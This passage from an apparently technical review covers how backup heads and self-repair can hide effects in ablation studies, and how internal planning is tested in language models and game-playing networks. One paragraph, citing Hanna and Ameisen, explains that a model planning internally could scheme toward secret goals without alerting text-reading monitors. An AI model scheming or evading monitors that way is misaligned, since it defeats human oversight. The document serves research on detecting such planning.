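No other model has a documented set of backup heads, so the experimenters studied induction, the continuation of repeated sequences. In each of eight models, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used the method to choose ten more heads. They removed all fourteen and measured how much the model's log-probability for the repeated tokens fell, then compared this with the drop from removing the primary set and ten random heads.

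The chosen heads did between 1.9 times (Pythia-160M) and 22.5 times (Qwen2.5-7B) as much damage as the random ones. The ratio averaged 6.7 over model families, or 3.6 without the model with the largest gain. But a gradient method that never removed the primary set averaged 6.9, and ranking heads by single ablation did better in three of the eight models. The results support looking for further heads after removing the obvious ones, but they don't show that conditional co-ablation is the best way to find them.

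The most direct test of whether the score measures repair gave a weak result. After ablating a primary set, the experimenters froze the remaining heads one at a time at their normal outputs. Any further loss was the repair that the frozen head had contributed. They did this for four kinds of primary set, with three sentence or sequence formats each, and compared the heads' ranking by repair with their ranking by score.

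The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but its mean was only +0.123, with a 95% interval from +0.047 to +0.201. The correlation was about +0.20 for the name movers and for induction heads, and +0.03 for the heads that detect a repeated word. Some of the weakness may come from ranking every head in the model, since most heads probably contribute almost no repair and their order is mostly noise. Even so, a head's score is a poor predictor of how much of the loss that head restores.

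### The need for a primary set

Conditional co-ablation requires the researcher to already have a list of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* treats finding that list as a separate problem. For the Mary-and-John task, the list came from years of work on one small model.

A researcher who has ablated one suspected component and found no effect can use that component as the primary set. If another component then matters much more than before, the null result probably reflects compensation. But a researcher who claims that a network has no mechanism of a certain kind anywhere has no primary set to remove. Guessing one is risky because the method ranks the candidates whatever the researcher removes. The matched wrong sets also produced a top eight, and nothing in the ranking showed that it was worthless.

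### Groups of components and matched controls

Another approach is to guess which components belong together and remove the whole group. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tried this on ten transformers trained to sort lists of numbers, each with four layers and 20 components. Ye grouped the components that had large gradients but mattered little when ablated alone. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

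Ye reports that removing the four components together does 14 times the damage that the single ablations predict, but this ratio divides the joint drop by the average single drop, not by the sum of the single drops. Four components that worked independently would already give a ratio of 4. The joint drop also varied from 10 to 73 points across the ten networks, and in two of them accuracy fell to zero. In most of the networks, the joint drop probably does exceed the sum of the single drops, because the single drops were tiny, but the excess is smaller than 14-fold.

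Ye also did not compare these groups with random groups of the same size. In a network of 20 components, removing several at once might do heavy damage whichever ones they are. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) includes this comparison in its method.

Xu starts from heads that tend to be active together. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded how strongly each head concentrated its attention on a single position, and marked the head as active if the value was above that head's median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate which heads tend to be active together, and a clustering algorithm to sort them into groups. To test a group, Xu set its heads' outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size. This approach needs neither a primary set nor a guess about what the heads do, though Xu used existing labels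 for the heads' functions to choose which group to test.

The clearest result was on ordinary text in OLMo 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Removing a group of ten heads cut the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly from 27.8% to 10.4%. The average loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token, rose from 6.03 to 7.47. Removing any one of the five random groups slightly lowered the loss.

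The result on artificial repeated sequences is harder to interpret, because OLMo 1B predicted only 1% of them correctly before any ablation. In Pythia 1B, on the same kind of sequences, removing a group of 25 heads spread over seven layers did only slightly more damage than removing random groups.

In Pythia 1B, the apparent effect of removing nine heads on ordinary text depended on the measure. The average loss rose by only 0.05, which alone could be mistaken for a null result, but the average logit of the correct token fell by 3.0 and accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%. Xu concludes that later parts of the network rebuilt some of what the heads had supplied. Part of the gap between the loss and the logit may have a simpler explanation, because if the ablation lowered every token's logit by a similar amount, the correct token's logit would fall while its probability, and so the loss, hardly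 changed. The drop in accuracy shows that the heads matter, but the drop in the logit does not by itself show repair.

The method failed on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Xu found a group of 22 heads whose joint activity was statistically clear, but removing the group lowered the loss more than removing random heads did. Heads can be active together without forming a circuit that the model needs.

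Five random groups are too few to support a strong claim. Even if the chosen group were no different from the random ones, removing it would do the most damage of the six one time in six. Getting that chance below 5% would take at least 20 random groups, and removing the chosen group would have to do more damage than removing any of them. Xu also reports differences of up to 50 standard deviations, but warns that one of the largest mostly reflects how similar the five random results happened to be.

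Xu compared whole groups of heads only with one another, so the results do not show whether the heads in a group back each other up. Testing that would also require comparing the effect of removing a whole group with the sum of the effects of removing each of its heads alone.

### When removing more does less damage

Removing more components sometimes does less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a clear example in GPT-2 small. An experimenter who removes a large part of a network and sees no effect therefore can't rule out the mechanisms inside that part.

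Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit with their values from sentences containing three unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

The other 118 heads explain the difference. With the circuit intact, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model on balance. With the circuit already ablated, ablating them raises it by about 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. If the two groups had independent effects, ablating both would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual drop is about 2.52 smaller because of the interaction between the circuit and the other heads.

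A large joint ablation can have no effect even when it removes a mechanism that supports the behaviour. The removed set may also contain components that oppose the behaviour once the mechanism is gone, and the two losses can cancel. In that case, removing the mechanism alone would have shown an effect. Enlarging the set until it surely contains the mechanism is therefore not a safe substitute for knowing where the mechanism is.

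## Ablation tests for internal planning

To claim that a network does not plan is to claim that it lacks a mechanism. Here, a network plans internally if it represents possible later states or outputs and uses them to choose its present step. For example, a language model plans if it settles on a rhyme and then writes a line that leads up to it, but not if it writes the line freely and looks for a rhyme only at the last word.

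In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if the same internal representation does two things. It must cause the model to produce a particular word later on (forward planning), and it must shape the words in between so that the later word fits (backward planning).

They also explain that AI safety researchers care about this because a model that can plan without writing the plan down could scheme (work towards secret goals) without alerting monitors that read its text. A mistaken report that a model has no internal planner would make such monitoring seem safer than it is.

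### Changing a planned rhyme

The best-known experiment on planning in a language model is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers approximated the MLP layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features, artificial units that often respond to one recognisable concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line.

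Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features and had the model rewrite the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", it ended in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. The words in the middle of the line changed along with the ending, which is the evidence for backward planning.

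If a researcher had suppressed the "rabbit" features and scored only whether the second line still rhymed, the score would not have changed, because "habit" also rhymes with "grab it". The researcher could have concluded that the features do nothing, or that the model does not plan its rhymes, even though the intervention had replaced the plan. The same score would have detected the injection of "green", which would have broken the rhyme.

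To check where the features matter, Lindsey and colleagues steered at each token of the prompt in turn, and only steering at the line break had an effect. This does not test whether another mechanism also represents the rhyme. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They write that either their features missed the planned words in the other half or the model does not always plan.

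### Plans in Sokoban and chess

A score that records only success can also miss a changed plan in a game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The network learned to play without being given an explicit model of the game. Bush and colleagues found directions in its activations that represent later moves, such as which way a box will next leave a given square.

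The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. Without intervention, the network takes the short one. To change its plan, they added a vector meaning "never" at the squares of the short route and a vector for a direction of movement at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route when they intervened in the third of its three layers.

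| Whose route they changed | Planning vectors | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 27.8% has a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so some random vectors worked far better than others. The network still solved the level in every successful case. If Bush and colleagues had recorded only whether it solved the level, replacing its plan would have appeared to have no effect.

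They applied the "never" vectors at every step because a single intervention might not have lasted. The network runs three rounds of computation per move and revises its plans as it goes. They intervened on one layer at a time, although all three layers represent the plan. Intervening on the first layer changed a box's route in only 56.2% of levels, possibly because the other layers still held the original plan.

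In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in the chess engine Leela's network, which chooses a move from the current position. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles that are hard to judge without considering future moves, because simpler rules might have been enough on easier positions. They then patched the activations on single squares. Patching the squares where pieces would land in later moves of the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's output.

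A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where learned priors override the look-ahead and the right move keeps only some residual probability. Ablating the look-ahead in these puzzles would probably not change the chosen move, so the paper measures how far the log-odds of the right move fall. This can reveal an effect even when the chosen move stays the same.

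### Looking ahead or looking back

A model can also rhyme without planning. Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, complete couplets. The larger models begin the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, they attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. If a model has both this mechanism and a planner, its lines might still rhyme after an experimenter ablates the planner.

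To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthened those from another couplet. The larger models then ended the second line on the new sound up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for their ordinary rhymes. But the words before the ending did not lead up to the new sound. When the researchers removed the last word of each line and steered the models towards the new sound again, the models reached it about equally often from the lines they had written under steering and from their original lines.

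The same family of models does plan over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "a" or "an" before it names the job. Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming word, such as "accountant", and set them to zero on examples that the model got right. This hurt performance on the "an" examples and left the "a" examples almost unchanged. "A" is the more common article, so a model that defaults to it is right whenever the job begins with a consonant. A researcher who tested only words like "biologist" would get a null result for these features, even though the model needs them for words like "accountant".

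Two controls support this reading. Zeroing random features sometimes hurt performance too, but strengthening random features never helped, while multiplying the planning features by five greatly improved performance on the "an" examples. The effects also shrank when the researchers froze the other features, so the planning features work partly through later features that promote "a" or "an".

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme to another by adding, at a single token, the average difference between its activations on lines with the two rhymes. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. If the remaining words lead towards the rhyme, the model will often supply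 it without seeing the first line. Every model scored above chance on ordinary lines, and scores on steered lines were about the same.

This regeneration score could be above chance without planning. A first line that ends in "night" probably makes the second line more likely to mention the moon, and a line about the moon is more likely to end in "light". Steering may transfer some of this topic effect, because lines that share a rhyme may also share topics. Topic might therefore explain part of the disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen about couplets, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

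### Null results at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues had found a plan at the line break in Claude, and two studies looked for one there in open models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. The table shows results from patching every layer at one token, with 95% intervals in brackets.

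| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% (66–82) | 2% (1–7) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% (83–94) | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% (77–91) | 67% (57–75) |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The large effects at the last word do not show planning, since a model that only looks back for a rhyme would read the same word. The other models may still plan despite the small effects at the line break, because they could form a plan at a later token.

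Ma and Rui also patched single attention heads at the line break of Gemma-3-27B, and no head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by the strength of their attention from the line break to the last word of the first line. Patching the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing. Patching the top five together switched the rhyme in 46% of lines, compared with 63% for replacing the whole residual stream at the best single layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. The single-head tests had therefore missed a mechanism that five heads carried together. In those tests, the unpatched heads may have kept supplying the original rhyme, or each head may add too little to change the word. A count of switched rhymes cannot distinguish these explanations, but a logit difference might.

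Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested smaller models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the line break never changed the rhyme at any of eight strengths. Jacopin then ran a stronger test on Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that, up to the line break, differed only in the last word of the third line. He replaced the entire residual stream at that line break, in every layer, with the other poem's. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

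Replacing everything at the line break leaves no backup at that token to hide an effect, but later tokens could still read the last word of the third line directly. Maar and colleagues suspect that this happens even in models that use the line break, because steering at the line break worked slightly less well than steering at the last word. In Gemma2 9B, two heads that carry the rhyme into the second line attend to both the last word and the line break. Jacopin describes the plan at the line break as "not recovered" rather than "refuted", and adds that larger models may behave differently.

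### Three ways behaviour can survive

After an ablation, a model might still rhyme because the same planner forms a new plan, as when Claude switched from "rabbit" to "habit". Or a second planner might take over, or a rule that involves no planning, such as looking back for the rhyming sound, might be enough. The rhyme rate can be the same in all three cases.

They differ in whether the words before the ending still lead up to it, which the regeneration score estimates. The researcher should measure this twice, once after ablating the suspected planner at a single token and once after ablating it at that token and every later one.

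| Why the line still rhymes | Score after ablation at one token | Score with ablation at every later token |
|---|---|---|
| The same planner forms a new plan | Unchanged | Falls to chance |
| A second planner takes over | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A non-planning rule is enough | Falls to chance | Falls to chance |

The table assumes that the ablation disables the whole planner. If it misses a part, that part can look like a second planner. If the undamaged model already scores at chance, the score gives no evidence of planning on those prompts, so it can't show whether the ablation removed any. In Sokoban, the equivalent measurement is the route the network takes, not whether it solves the level.

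### Checking a null result

In a hypothetical case, a researcher suspects that five attention heads hold the planned rhyme. The model rhymes on 240 of 400 couplets before the researcher ablates the heads and on 236 after.

The researcher should first record the words in the line as well as the rhyme rate, and check that the intervention does not itself produce the measured result. When Jacopin steered towards "around", the number of lines ending in that rhyme rose from 21 to 38 of 720. But steering also put "around" at the start of most lines, and some lines repeated it at the end. When lines with the injected word before the last word were excluded, steering reduced the count from 20 to 4.

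In a positive control, the researcher ablates components known to affect rhyming, chosen so that the ablation disturbs the residual stream about as much as ablating the suspected planner does. If rhyming then drops sharply, the procedure can detect an effect of that size. In Jacopin's steering experiment, the injected word became the first word of 703 of 720 lines, compared with none normally, so the intervention clearly affected the output. A positive control does not show whether the suspected planner has a backup, because the control components may have none.

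The researcher repeats the ablation at several known strengths, in case the null result holds at only one. In Jacopin's tests, the most effective strength was 1 for one combination of model and features and 25 for others, so testing a single strength would have been misleading. A backup that compensates in exact proportion to the ablation would still hide the planner.

In **denoising**, the researcher puts the heads' outputs from one couplet into a run on a couplet with a different rhyme and checks whether the first rhyme appears. If it does, the heads can carry a plan even though ablating them changed nothing. The second couplet's own rhyme can compete with the patch, so using a first line that ends in a word with few rhymes may help. If the first rhyme does not appear, that does not rule out a planner that needs other components to work.

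The researcher can ablate the heads while freezing suspected backups at their outputs from a normal run. Those outputs no longer match once the model writes different words, so the researcher can feed the same second line into both runs and measure the probability the model assigns to its words. If freezing lowers that probability, the frozen parts were compensating for the ablated heads. If it doesn't, the model may still be relying on backups that were active all along or on routes the researcher did not freeze.

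**Joint ablation.** To test for a second planner, the researcher next removes the five heads together with components that become more important once the heads are gone, and compares the result with removing random sets of the same size. Also removing the last word of the first line would make this a poor test, because a non-planning rule needs that word too. The test would miss a planner in any set the researcher did not try.

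The researcher adds harder prompts, on which a simple rule should fail. For rhymes, these could be endings that need some preparation, such as "in the night", where Hanna and Ameisen found features for the final word active a few words early. The researcher should report results on the hard prompts separately, because a combined score can hide a large drop. If 10 of 100 prompts need "an", and ablation cuts correct answers on them from 9 to 3 while the other 90 stay correct, the total falls only from 99 to 93. Even separate results cover only the kinds of planning that the prompts require.

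In the invented case, rhyming fell by 1 percentage point. If the two sets of lines are independent samples, the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 6 points to a fall of about 8, so the result does not rule out a fall that large. Repeated samples from the same prompt also provide less evidence than samples from separate prompts. Ma and Rui drew 100 lines per condition from only five pairs of couplets, and treated each pair as one independent unit when calculating their layer-by-layer intervals. The upper limit on the effect at the line break reached 21% in some models, even though the estimated effect was close to zero.

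The bound applies to the loss that remains after self-repair. If self-repair made up for 70% of the heads' direct contribution, that contribution could be as large as 0.33 logits even with a measured loss of at most 0.1.

If every check found nothing, the researcher could report that ablating these five heads lowered rhyming by no more than 8 points on these 400 couplets. The report could add that the same method detected a control of similar size, and that none of the tested doses or joint ablations revealed a hidden effect. It should also list the untested tokens, components and kinds of prompt, since a planner could still operate in any of them.
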